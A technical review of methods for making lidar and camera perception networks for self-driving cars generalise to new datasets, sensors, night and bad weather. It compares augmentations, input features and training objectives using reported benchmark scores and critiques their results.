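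The benefit depended on whether the vectors were learned and on the number of viewing-angle groups. The Waymo score was 41.6 with random vectors instead of learned ones, 40.4 with one viewing-angle group instead of 12, and 40.3 with 360 groups. Lehner and colleagues compared these versions partly by their Waymo scores, so this target dataset may have influenced the final design.

*3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) extends the method to segmentation. Lehner and colleagues trained Cylinder3D on SemanticKITTI, deforming only the cars. mIoU rose from 29.4 to 37.7 on Waymo and from 30.0 to 31.6 on nuScenes, but fell from 64.4 to 63.9 on SemanticKITTI. They attribute the small gain on nuScenes partly to its sparse scans.

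Better recognition of cars explains little of the gain on Waymo. The score for cars rose by 10.3 points, which adds less than 1 point to an average over 12 classes, so other classes must have improved too. The vectors in this version also change the echo strength of the points, and the networks may have learned to rely on it less, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

### Training on several datasets

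Developers can also add variety by using more real data. Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained detectors on three of four datasets (KITTI, Waymo, nuScenes and ONCE) and tested them on the fourth. They took the same number of scans from each training dataset so that Waymo would not dominate. They also merged the classes into five common ones and shifted the scans vertically to account for the lidars' different mounting heights.

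They also pasted objects from each dataset into scans from the others. A KITTI street could then contain a car recorded by Waymo's lidar, so one scan could include several point patterns. The table gives the AP, averaged over classes, for CenterPoint trained this way and for versions trained on single datasets. All versions processed about a million scans in total, so a difference between them comes from variety rather than longer training.

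| Target | Average of single sources | Best single source | Three sources | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 29.9 | 43.0 (ONCE) | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| ONCE | 16.5 | 28.8 (Waymo) | 32.3 | 60.2 |
| nuScenes | 4.9 | 7.2 (Waymo) | 11.0 | 18.4 |
| Waymo | 5.6 | 13.0 (ONCE) | 6.4 | 40.2 |

*MDT3D* reports an average score of 38.2 on ONCE with three source datasets, but its scores for the five classes average 32.3. With the lower average, the apparent benefit of pasting objects across datasets falls from 9.6 points to about 3.7, if the score without pasting is correct.

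Detectors trained on three source datasets scored higher than the average single-source detector on every target, which matters because nobody knows in advance which source will work best. But they beat the best single-source detector on only two targets, and on Waymo they scored half as much as detectors trained on ONCE alone. Adding datasets evidently doesn't help if they resemble the target less than those already in use.

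Training on more than one dataset helped more consistently in segmentation. Rist, Triess and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion*, trained on pairs of datasets and tested on a third. With ordinary training, adding SemanticKITTI to Waymo raised mIoU on nuScenes from 43.4 to 52.7, and adding it to nuScenes raised mIoU on Waymo from 45.0 to 50.6. On SemanticKITTI, training on Waymo and nuScenes gave 52.0, compared with 49.2 for Waymo alone. Unlike Soum-Fontez and colleagues, they did not divide a fixed number of scans among the datasets, so part of these gains may come from more data.

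### Changing the network's input features

The largest recent gain came from *GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025), which uses no new augmentation. Most lidar detectors receive each point's coordinates relative to the sensor. The paper argues that a detector can then learn where cars usually are in the source data instead of what they look like. This shortcut fails when a new dataset has a different sensor mounting height or point pattern.

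They therefore removed the absolute coordinates. The software describes the points in each voxel by their covariance,

Σ = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

where N is the number of points in the voxel and μ is their mean position. The covariance records how far the points spread in each direction, so it distinguishes a flat roof from a vertical door. It stays the same wherever the car stands. The network still knows where each voxel lies from its place in the grid. A second feature records position within the voxel. The printed formula for it always gives zero, because it subtracts the mean from itself, but the feature worked well in the experiments, so the code presumably measures the offset from a fixed point in the voxel.

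The table gives each version's AP for cars, using the Voxel R-CNN detector and an overlap threshold of 0.7. Part-aware augmentation alters parts of cars. *Domain Generalization of 3D Object Detection by Density-Resampling* (2023) changes the point density according to the physics of the sensor. It also trains the network to reconstruct scans, and continues this task on the target scans during testing.

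| Method | Waymo to KITTI | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.3 | 28.8 | 19.1 |
| Part-aware augmentation | 17.6 | 32.4 | 18.1 |
| *3D-VField* | 19.4 | 29.2 | 18.9 |
| Density resampling | 20.2 | 33.1 | 22.3 |
| *GBlobs* | 78.8 | 54.0 | 20.1 |

Learned deformations gave almost no improvement in this test. They bend a car's surface but leave the labelled box unchanged, so they don't train the detector on cars of other sizes. Density resampling helped most when the point density differed between datasets.

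*GBlobs* quadrupled the Waymo-to-KITTI score, although the detector had no information about German cars. Standard training already included ground-truth sampling, rotation, scaling and flips, so these had not removed the shortcut. Most of the gain came from leaving out the coordinates, not from the covariance. When Malić and colleagues gave the detector only the points' relative distances within a voxel, it scored 74.6. Adding the covariance but keeping the coordinates raised the average nuScenes-to-KITTI AP only from 21.1 to 22.5, compared with 37.6 without the coordinates.

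This complicates the explanation based on car size. Car sizes differ, and correcting for the difference helps, but a detector without absolute coordinates seems able to measure unfamiliar cars without that correction. Shifting whole scans up and down during training might weaken the same shortcut, but the experiment did not test this.

*GBlobs* also improved training on several datasets. With three source datasets, CenterPoint scored 53.9 on KITTI, 37.8 on ONCE and 23.8 on Waymo, well above the *MDT3D* scores, but only 8.2 on nuScenes. In nuScenes scans, 94 percent of the occupied voxels contain only one or two points, too few to describe a surface. Malić and colleagues expect such sparse lidars to disappear soon. Until then, a developer moving to a sparse lidar has more reason to use beam downsampling.

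The method also won a 2025 contest on unfamiliar lidar positions, as Malić and colleagues report in *GBlobs: Local LiDAR Geometry for Improved Sensor Placement Generalization* (2025). *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), the organisers' account, likewise attributes the method's success to removing the reliance on absolute coordinates.

### Changing what the network has to predict

Rist and colleagues left both the scans and the input features alone and gave the network more to predict. Normally, a segmentation network learns only from the points in the current scan, which all lie on the source lidar's scan lines. It can come to depend on that pattern, especially on the ground. Their method has four steps:

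1. The software merges successive scans into one dense scene, using the vehicle's recorded motion. It removes moving objects from all scans but the current one, since they would leave trails.
2. It adds points along each laser ray between the sensor and the surface, and labels them as free space.
3. The network receives a single ordinary scan but has to predict the class at all these places, including those between the scan lines.
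4. In use, the software ignores the free-space class and asks only about the points in the scan.

The table gives the mIoU on the target. DGLSS, an earlier method, randomly thins the training scans and trains the network to treat the dense and thinned versions alike.

| Source and target | Ordinary training | Merged scans as labels | DGLSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to Waymo | 45.0 | 52.5 | – |
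| Waymo to nuScenes | 43.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| nuScenes to SemanticKITTI | 48.7 | 47.2 | – |
| Waymo to SemanticKITTI | 49.2 | 47.5 | 51.2 |
| SemanticKITTI to nuScenes | 36.4 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| SemanticKITTI to Waymo | 36.3 | 36.0 | 40.7 |

The method improved transfer between nuScenes and Waymo by about 7 points but worsened transfer to or from SemanticKITTI by up to 2. Rist and colleagues suspect this is because nuScenes and Waymo come mainly from dense cities, while SemanticKITTI also includes highways and less built-up areas. With a slightly different set of classes, however, the method improved transfer between SemanticKITTI and nuScenes by 4.2 points in one direction and 1.0 in the other.

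Thinning the scans worked better when the training data came from SemanticKITTI, though DGLSS uses a different network, so not all of the difference comes from the augmentation. Sanchez and colleagues' method, which gives the network several merged scans as input, did even better on the second set of classes. Rist and colleagues conclude that altering the input remains a strong approach and suggest combining it with their own method. They tested only segmentation, so the effect on object detection is unknown.

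### Traffic on the other side of the road

No published study appears to have tested whether mirrored training scans help a lidar detector in a country that drives on the other side of the road. The nearest evidence concerns steering and planning.

In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) trained PilotNet, a network that predicts the steering angle from a camera image, on American recordings and tested it on Australian highways. Training on mirrored images alone gave the largest mean squared error, 930. After further training on Australian images, however, the network that had started with mirrored images had the smallest error, 3.5.

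The paper attributes the poor result without Australian data to mirrored signs and other misleading details. Another possible cause is that the steering angles were left unchanged. Mirroring turns a left bend into a right bend, so the angle has to change sign, but the paper's description of the method mentions flipping only the images. A network trained with unchanged angles would tend to steer the wrong way. The predictions of the network trained on flipped images did run opposite to the correct angles, but so did those of the network trained on the original images, though less strongly.

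For planning, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* reports that mirroring the target city's map helped only slightly when driving policies were transferred between Boston and Singapore. The remaining differences between the cities probably include road geometry, junction layout, lane width and traffic density.

A lidar detector should depend less than a planner on which side of the road traffic uses, and many detectors already train with random flips. The nuScenes data would allow a direct test of these flips, because the same type of vehicle recorded right-hand traffic in Boston and left-hand traffic in Singapore. Researchers could train a detector on the Boston data with and without flips and compare the two versions on the Singapore data.

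## Lidar in real fog, rain and snow

Researchers have tried two ways of preparing lidar networks for bad weather, both more direct than the augmentations that made little difference in Kirkland's rain. One uses the sensor's physics to calculate how a clear scan would have looked in fog or snow. The other jitters and drops points without modelling any particular weather.

### What weather does to a laser pulse

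Water droplets and snowflakes absorb or scatter part of each pulse, so the echo from a car or wall returns weaker, and the sensor misses it if it is too faint. The droplets and flakes also reflect some light straight back. If that echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar records a false point in mid-air and loses the real one. According to *Towards Generalized Range-View LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather*, raindrops tend to cause isolated false points, while snowflakes tend to cause dense groups of them.

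False points from fog appear unevenly around the vehicle. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) shows a foggy road with a hill on the left and open ground on the right. The lidar recorded false points only on the right, because the nearby hill on the left returned stronger echoes than the fog. Some lidars can report the last echo of each pulse as well as the strongest. The last echoes were less noisy but still included many false points.

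### Simulating fog and snow on clear scans

The fog simulation by Hahner and colleagues processes a clear scan one point at a time:

1. It weakens the echo of a point at distance R₀ from i to i · exp(−2αR₀), where α describes the density of the fog. The factor 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice.
2. It calculates how strongly the fog itself would reflect the pulse at each distance up to R₀, in steps of 10 centimetres, and finds the peak.
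3. If the fog's echo is stronger than the object's, it moves the point along its ray to the distance of that peak, multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. Without this factor, all false points would lie on a circle around the sensor.
4. Otherwise, it leaves the point in place with its weakened echo.

With α = 0.06 per metre (a visibility of about 50 metres), the echo from an object 10 metres away keeps 30 percent of its strength, and the echo from one 30 metres away keeps less than 3 percent. This is why the hill's echo was stronger than the fog's, but the open ground's was not. The procedure never deletes points, so distant regions become empty only because their points move towards the vehicle. A real sensor also loses echoes that are too faint to register.

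Snow consists of separate particles, so a single density value does not describe it well. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, scatter virtual snowflakes around the sensor for each scan line, with the number of flakes set by the snowfall rate. They then work out which flakes each beam hits. The echo of flake j is proportional to

ρ θⱼ / (Θ Rⱼ²),

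where ρ is its reflectivity, θⱼ/Θ the share of the beam it blocks and Rⱼ its distance. Suppose a flake 5 metres away blocks 5 percent of a beam that would otherwise hit a car 50 metres away. If both reflect light equally well, the flake's echo is about five times as strong as the car's, and the lidar records the flake. An earlier simulation called LISA weakened all points according to distance. This one changes only the points whose beams meet a snowflake.

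The same paper also simulates wet roads, which it identifies as the main cause of missing road points in bad weather. A film of water reflects much of the light away from the sensor. The simulation uses the optics of thin water layers to calculate how much light still returns at a given water depth and beam angle.

Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors on 3,469 clear-weather scenes from Seeing Through Fog (STF), a dataset from northern Europe, and tested them on its real foggy scenes. Adding simulated fog to the training scans significantly improved detection. In the snow study, simulated snow consistently improved several detectors on STF's real snowy scenes without making them worse in clear weather, and it did better than competing simulations. The training and test scenes come from the same recording campaign and the same lidar, so these tests isolate the effect of weather better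 than most, but they do not show whether the benefit would remain if the sensor changed too. According to its documentation, the published snow code, *LiDAR snow sim*, was tested only on STF.

### PointDR and the SemanticSTF test

For segmentation, the usual test trains a network on clear SemanticKITTI scans and scores it on the 250 validation scans of SemanticSTF, which Xiao and colleagues selected from STF. They also proposed the first method for this test, PointDR, which works as follows:

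1. The software makes two copies of each training scan. It rotates and scales the first copy, and additionally flips and jitters the second, drops some of its points and adds noise.
2. The network learns to label the first copy in the ordinary way.
3. From the first copy, the software also calculates an average feature vector for each class and keeps a running average B of it over many scans.
4. The network learns to give each point in the second copy a feature vector f close to the average of its own class, B₊, and far from the others, by minimising −log[exp(f·B₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(f·Bⱼ/τ)], where τ sets how sharply it separates the classes.

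The table gives mIoU by weather type. *UniMix* (2024) combines physical weather simulation with mixing of scans. Its row comes from a later comparison.

| Training on SemanticKITTI | Dense fog | Light fog | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 29.5 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| Random point drop | 29.3 | 25.6 | 29.4 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
| Added noise points | 26.3 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 24.5 | 25.9 |
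| PointDR | 31.3 | 29.7 | 31.9 | 26.2 | 28.6 |
| *UniMix* | 34.8 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Oracle | 51.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 | 53.7 | 54.7 |

Simple perturbations added about 1.5 points overall. Noise points lowered the score in dense fog, perhaps because they were scattered through the whole space, whereas fog produces false points mainly near the sensor. PointDR closed about a seventh of the gap to the oracle. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the perturbations, because Xiao and colleagues did not test the strongly perturbed copies with ordinary training. The method scored 27.4 without the running average.

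The rain scores are the least reliable, because only about 14 of the validation scans show rain.

PointDR did as well as adaptation methods that used unlabelled SemanticSTF scans. The best of those methods scored 28.4. The choice of network made a larger difference. Scores for five published networks trained on SemanticKITTI ranged from 7.3 for Cylinder3D to 25.3 for RandLA-Net.

### Selective jitter and learned point drop

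In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather*, Park, Kim and Shim (2024) first tested which kinds of damage to lidar scans affect segmentation. They distorted clear-weather SemanticKITTI scans in four ways and measured the mIoU of a network that scored 63.9 on the original scans.

| Distortion | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting 50% or 90% of points | 61.8 | 27.7 |
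| Moving 50% or 90% of points to a tenth of their distance | 57.2 | 24.3 |
| Jitter with a spread of 5 or 25 cm | 53.2 | 35.0 |
| Reducing echo strength at random | 62.3 | 56.8 |

Losing half of the lidar points had little effect, but 5 centimetres of jitter in their positions lowered the score by more than 10 points. Park and colleagues concluded that training should concentrate on jitter and point loss.

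Their selective jitter adds noise to the position and echo strength of all points within a random range of angles, and of all points closer than a random distance. The remaining points receive noise only along the laser ray. The reasoning is that rain and snow disturb only some beams.

For point drop, a second network learns by reinforcement learning which points to delete and how many. It is rewarded when the deletion increases the segmentation network's error or uncertainty. The segmentation network therefore trains on scans that lack the points it relies on most, and random deletion rarely produces such scans.

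Park and colleagues used the same segmentation network as the PointDR study, but with twice as many channels per layer. In the table, each row below PointDR adds one operation to the row above it, starting from the baseline.

| Training | Dense fog | Light fog | Rain | Snow | All | SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.7 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |
| PointDR, retrained | 37.3 | 33.5 | 35.5 | 26.9 | 33.9 | – |
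| Jitter by angle | 33.3 | 35.4 | 37.8 | 31.6 | 36.8 | 62.1 |
| Jitter by distance | 34.8 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 29.9 | 37.6 | 63.0 |
| Jitter along the ray | 33.4 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 33.5 | 38.7 | 61.2 |
| Learned point drop | 36.0 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 33.1 | 39.5 | 62.8 |

The overall score can be higher than all four weather scores, probably because some rare classes barely occur in one kind of weather and lower the average score for that weather.

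Jitter accounts for 7.3 of the 8.1 points gained, and the learned drop, which is far more complicated, accounts for 0.8. The drop helped most in dense fog, where many lidar points go missing, but the simpler PointDR still scored higher there. In snow, the learned drop slightly lowered the score. Park and colleagues suspect this is because it removes lidar points everywhere, while snowy weather removes them mainly from wet or icy ground.

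It is less clear why the jitter works. Its spread was only 1 centimetre, less than the lidar's own measurement error, so it can hardly resemble the effect of a snowstorm. The jitter may mainly stop the network from relying on very fine surface detail. It also alters echo strength, so it may make the network rely less on that too.

The method also improved two other networks, SPVCNN from 28.1 to 38.4 and CENet from 14.2 to 22.0. On SemanticKITTI-C, the set of artificially corrupted scans, SPVCNN gained only 0.4 points, from 52.5 to 52.9, so testing on artificial corruptions alone would not have revealed its 10-point gain in real weather.

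Later papers report smaller benefits from this method. Cheong and An (2025), in *Source-Only Cross-Weather LiDAR via Geometry-Aware Point Drop*, report a score of 35.8 for it, compared with the 39.5 that Park and colleagues published. They added information about the local arrangement of points, so that the learned drop concentrates on edges, corners and sparse regions. This raised the score to 39.2, which is 3.4 points above their baseline but slightly below Park and colleagues' figure. Versions of their method with parts missing scored between 37.9 and 38.4, about 1 point below the complete design. They also compared four settings directly on SemanticSTF, with scores from 37.1 to 39.2, and their headline result is the best of the four.

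### Stronger perturbations and spoiled labels

A strongly perturbed car can end up looking like a bush while its points still carry the label "car". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, argue that this problem has forced earlier methods to keep their perturbations mild. They jitter points with a spread of 0.01 to 0.05, delete 20 to 80 percent of them, and mix scans. Their method, A3Point, then looks for regions where the perturbation has spoiled the label:

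1. On unaltered scans, an auxiliary network learns which mistakes the segmentation network normally makes, such as confusing road with pavement. It stores 32 typical patterns of predictions for each class.
2. The segmentation network labels the perturbed scan, and the software compares its predictions with the stored patterns for the correct class.
3. Where the predictions fit, any mistake is an ordinary one, and training uses the original label.
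4. Where they don't fit, the software assumes that the perturbation has changed what the region looks like. It drops the label and trains the network towards the most similar pattern from any class.

The table gives the mIoU for different strengths of perturbation, with and without this correction.

| Perturbation | SemanticKITTI | SemanticKITTI, corrected | SemanticSTF | SemanticSTF, corrected |
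|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 62.6 | 31.4 | 31.8 |
| Light | 61.2 | 62.4 | 37.6 | 38.5 |
| Moderate | 59.7 | 61.0 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Heavy | 55.5 | 58.7 | 37.1 | 40.5 |
| Random strength | 60.4 | 62.5 | 38.7 | 41.3 |

Light perturbation was enough for most of the improvement in real weather. Increasing it from moderate to heavy made the uncorrected network worse in both tests, as expected if heavy perturbation spoils the labels. The correction added 2.6 points when the perturbation strength was random and almost eliminated the loss in clear weather. A3Point improved most on the results of Park and colleagues in dense fog, where it scored 41.1, and in snow, where it scored 37.2.

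Perturbations of random strength scored 38.7 even without the correction, the same as selective jitter without the learned drop. Choosing carefully which points to disturb therefore seems to matter less than disturbing points at all. The comparison is not exact, because Li and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data and Park and colleagues for 15.

The ranking of methods changes when models are trained on SynLiDAR, a dataset of simulated clear-weather scans. PointDR and the method by Park and colleagues both scored about 20, within 0.3 points of each other. *UniMix*, which uses physical weather simulation, scored 23.4, while uncorrected perturbations of random strength scored 24.9 and A3Point scored 27.2. So the results don't yet show that either generic perturbation or simulation is always better.

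### What the network contributes

Changing the network can raise scores as much as perturbing the data. Doubling the number of channels accounts for most of the difference between the two baselines, 24.4 and 31.4, although they also come from different research groups. PointDR's score rose along with the baseline, from 28.6 to 33.9. Comparing the 39.5 of Park and colleagues with PointDR's original 28.6 instead of 33.9 would therefore make the advantage of their augmentation appear to be 10.9 points rather than 5.6.

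*Towards Explicit Geometry-Reflectance Collaboration for Generalized LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* reports the largest gain, 18.1 points, with only standard augmentations. Its network processes point positions and echo strengths in separate branches and combines them late, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. All three versions in the table have the smaller number of channels.

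| Network | Dense fog | Light fog | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with echo strength | 29.5 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| Plain, without echo strength | 32.3 | 37.7 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 37.3 |
| Two branches | 38.1 | 40.1 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 42.5 |

Leaving out echo strength added 12.9 points, more than two thirds of the gain, and lowered the score on SemanticKITTI by only 1.2 points. The two-branch design added the other 5.2 points. But the scores in the first row match those published by Xiao and colleagues in every class, which suggests that the paper reused them. The paper's own networks were trained with random point drop and flips, so these augmentations may account for part of the 12.9 points.

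With the larger number of channels, the two-branch network reached 43.7, higher than A3Point's 41.3. The 2026 A3Point paper calls its result the best so far but leaves the two-branch network out of its comparison.

Park and colleagues found that distorting echo strength did little harm, but they used random noise, which leaves the typical echo of a road or a wall about as strong as before. A systematic shift, in which every road looks darker than in training, could do far more damage. This may explain the large effect of echo strength here.

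### How much of the loss is due to weather

SemanticKITTI and SemanticSTF were recorded in different places and weather, but with closely related sensors. Xiao and colleagues identify SemanticSTF's lidar as a Velodyne HDL-64 S3D, and Hahner and colleagues state that KITTI used the same sensor as STF. Two units can still differ in mounting height and in how they report echo strength, which the manufacturer calibrates separately for each laser.

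The results in light fog suggest that these other differences matter a lot. Light fog barely changes a scan, yet the larger baseline network scored 30.1 there, less than half of its 63.9 on SemanticKITTI and slightly less than in dense fog. The scans are readable, since the oracle scored 54.6 on them. Leaving out echo strength helped by 11.7 points in light fog but only 2.8 in dense fog. If weather were the main reason for the change in echo strength, the gain would probably be larger in dense fog. Sanchez and colleagues found the same benefit on a university campus with no bad weather.

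Much of these methods' gain on SemanticSTF may therefore come from better transfer to a new place and a new lidar unit, which is useful but not the same as robustness to weather. SemanticSTF has no clear-weather scans to use as a control. STF does, so researchers could label a few hundred of them and measure the two effects separately.

The scoring also leaves out one of the main dangers of snow, which is that a network may mistake a flurry in the lane for a pedestrian and the vehicle might brake hard. Xiao and colleagues labelled snowflakes and unrecognisable snow-covered ground as "invalid", and these points are excluded from the test, so a network that makes this mistake doesn't lower its score.

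## Cameras at night, in rain and in fog

Most studies of how well camera detectors work in darkness and bad weather use the same test, which Aming Wu and Cheng Deng built in 2022 from existing driving datasets. Researchers train a detector only on clear daytime images, then score it on images taken on clear nights, at rainy dusk, on rainy nights and on foggy days.

### The five-condition test

The detector draws 2D boxes around people, riders, cars, buses, trucks, bicycles and motorcycles. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5, and the score is the AP averaged over the seven classes. The counts in the table come from *RT-SDGOD* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real-time detectors. The image descriptions follow *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026). BDD100K is a large American driving dataset, and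 Cityscapes is a mostly German one.

| Set | Images | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, training | 19,395 | Real photographs from BDD100K |
| Clear day, test | 8,313 | Real photographs from BDD100K |
| Clear night | 26,158 | Real photographs from BDD100K |
| Rainy dusk | 3,501 | Rendered from BDD100K images taken at dawn or dusk |
| Rainy night | 2,494 | Synthesised from the clear-night images |
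| Foggy day | 3,775 | Real photographs in bad weather, mixed with Cityscapes images with simulated fog |

Clear night is therefore the only unseen condition that consists entirely of real photographs. Wang, Deng and colleagues (*FOUND*, 2025) say only that some of the rainy and foggy images are synthetic, so the rainy sets may include some real rain. Even so, a good score on them mainly shows that a detector works in rendered rain. The foggy set also comes from a different country and camera, so a low score there isn't due to fog alone.

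### How the main augmentations work

Altering a whole street image at once can move objects out of their boxes or make them unrecognisable. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection*, avoid this with a method called OA-DG:

1. The software divides an image into labelled objects, background and random rectangles.
2. It applies a different random change of colour or geometry to each region. It keeps geometric changes to an object within that object's region, so the labelled position stays correct.
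3. It blends each altered region with the original, I′ = m I_aug + (1 − m) I_orig. For objects that stand out little, such as a plain grey car, it tends to choose a smaller m, because a strong change could erase them.
4. During training, the detector has to predict similar class probabilities for the original and altered versions of each object. It also learns to give objects of the same class similar features.

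*PhysAug* takes its changes from a model of how light travels through the air. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) calculate the new image as

I′ = J ∗ G + Σᵢ MᵢSᵢ + Λ,

where J is the original image, ∗ stands for filtering, and G is a 3 × 3 filter with random weights. The filter is meant to imitate uneven lighting. Each Sᵢ is a wave pattern of random frequency and direction, multiplied by a matrix Mᵢ of random numbers to imitate droplets and dust, and Λ is light scattered by the air.

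*PhysAug* is less physical than its derivation suggests, and is probably best understood as random filtering with added noise and brightness. The same small filter acts on the whole image, so it can't darken just one side of a street. A wave multiplied by an independent random number at each pixel is essentially noise. Λ is the same at every distance, unlike the effect of real fog.

In *Improving Single Domain-Generalized Object Detection*, Danish, Khan and colleagues (2024) first train a detector on images altered in many ways, then add an alignment step. This step penalises the detector if the classes or boxes it predicts for the same object differ between the original and altered images.

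*FOUND* makes its changes in the frequency domain. In the Fourier transform, each wave pattern has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes its position. Amplitudes carry much of an image's style and lighting, and phases most of its shapes. The software mixes the amplitudes of two training images,

A′ = (1 − λ) A₁ + λ A₂,

with λ drawn between 0 and 1, and keeps the phases of the first. The shapes stay roughly where they were, so the boxes remain valid. But both images come from clear days, so the mixture can't add the look of a street lit by headlights.

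### Scores with an older detector

The table gives results for Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015 that most of these studies use. All rows except *FOUND* come from the comparison by Xu and colleagues. The last column is the average over the four unseen conditions.

| Training | Clear day | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.4 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 33.1 | 28.6 |
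| OA-DG, image changes only | 56.4 | 38.6 | 33.8 | 14.8 | 38.1 | 31.3 |
| OA-DG, complete | 55.8 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 31.8 |
| Danish and colleagues, image changes only | 50.6 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 35.6 | 33.5 |
| Danish and colleagues, with alignment | 52.8 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 24.1 | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| *FOUND* | 53.5 | 39.1 | 35.4 | 20.8 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| *PhysAug* | 60.2 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 23.1 | 40.8 | 37.5 |

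Xu and colleagues report an average of 30.2 for the baseline and a gain of 7.3 points for *PhysAug*, but their four baseline scores average 28.6, which makes the gain 8.9 points.

*PhysAug* raised the clear-day score even more, by 9.8 points, so much of its benefit is unrelated to darkness or weather. Some of the gain may also come from comparison with a weak baseline, since published clear-day scores for ordinary Faster R-CNN range from 48.1 to 56.2. Its published averages for unseen conditions vary less, from 26.2 to 28.6.

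OA-DG's image changes helped more in fog, where they added 5.0 points, than on rainy nights, where they added only 0.2. The changes used by Danish and colleagues helped more on rainy nights, adding 7.4 points compared with 2.5 in fog.

*FOUND* started from a stronger baseline, CLIP the Gap, which averaged 31.6 on the unseen conditions. CLIP the Gap shifts the detector's features according to written descriptions of weather and time of day, such as rain at dusk. Lee and colleagues object that it needs hints about the target domain, which makes it a mild form of adaptation.

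In the *FOUND* experiments, altering every training image lowered the score in fog from 38.5 to 33.2, although scores in rainy dusk and rainy night improved slightly. Adding a training objective that keeps features of the same class close together raised the fog score to 35.2, and altering only half of the images with that objective in place raised it to 38.9. As with Gaussian noise, the network seems to need unaltered images too. Wang and colleagues did not report results for altering half of the images without the extra objective, so it is unclear whether the objective is needed when only half are altered.

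A newer method does slightly better with a teacher network. In *CD-FKD*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) train a detector on images shrunk to as little as 60 percent of their size and corrupted in one of 15 ways. The detector learns to reproduce the features that a fixed teacher detector extracts from the clean originals. This raised the average score in unseen conditions from 27.2 to 38.3 and the clear-day score from 54.9 to 62.7. The paper describes the corruptions as independent of the target domains, but they come from ImageNet-C, which includes simulated fog, and the fog in the foggy test set is also partly simulated.

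### The same augmentations on newer detectors

In *RT-SDGOD*, Zhang and colleagues studied how well real-time detectors generalise when developers may change only the training and must leave the network's computation at test time unchanged. They compared nine recent detectors, then added six augmentation methods to the best of them, RF-DETR. The table shows a selection, with averages over the unseen conditions only. MAD uses adversarial training to make the network ignore features that don't determine an object's class.

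| Detector | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day | Unseen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETRv3 | 46.7 | 39.1 | 16.9 | 40.1 | 35.7 |
| YOLOv12 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 22.4 | 43.0 | 38.4 |
| RT-DETRv4 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 27.5 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| DEIMv2 | 52.1 | 51.0 | 32.9 | 43.4 | 44.9 |
| RF-DETR | 56.4 | 52.6 | 33.5 | 48.2 | 47.7 |
| RF-DETR with OA-DG | 56.7 | 54.8 | 34.1 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
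| RF-DETR with *PhysAug* | 56.9 | 55.2 | 37.4 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| RF-DETR with MAD | 57.1 | 54.7 | 36.9 | 48.9 | 49.4 |

Choosing RF-DETR instead of RT-DETRv3 added 12 points, while the best augmentation added 1.7. RF-DETR without any of these augmentations scored 10 points higher than Faster R-CNN with *PhysAug*. The nine detectors each have between 26 and 34 million parameters, but RF-DETR needs about a third more computation than the next most demanding one.

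The remaining benefit of augmentation was mostly in the rainy sets, where the images are largely synthetic. The six methods added 0.6 to 4.1 points on rainy nights, but the change on real photographs of clear nights was between −0.2 and +0.8 points.

Even some of the larger gains come mostly from a single class. *PhysAug* raised DEIMv2's score at rainy dusk from 51.0 to 54.6, but about 70 percent of that improvement came from motorcycles, whose AP rose from 47.5 to 65.6. The AP for cars rose by 0.8.

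In bad conditions, detectors fail mainly by missing objects. RF-DETR missed 8.6 percent of objects on clear days, 11.9 percent on clear nights, 26.7 percent on rainy nights and 28.6 percent in fog. When Zhang and colleagues gradually strengthened artificial weather and lighting changes, misses kept increasing, while confusion between classes hardly rose and false alarms became slightly rarer. They also found that confident detections often depended on a few small parts of an object. Blurring those parts sharply lowered the confidence, while blurring random parts of similar size barely changed it.

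The paper's own training method, RT-SDGDet, therefore makes the detector use several different parts of each object. It reached an unseen average of 50.8 and cut the misses to 21.6 percent on rainy nights and 24.5 percent in fog. Without its final step, which compares each image with a version altered by MAD, the average was 50.0, still higher than with any of the six augmentations.

### Large pretrained vision models

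Some of the newer detectors' advantage comes from pretraining. RF-DETR builds on DINOv2, and RT-DETRv4 learned from DINOv3, two vision models that Meta trained on huge collections of unlabelled images. Comparing detectors therefore doesn't fully separate the effects of design and pretraining.

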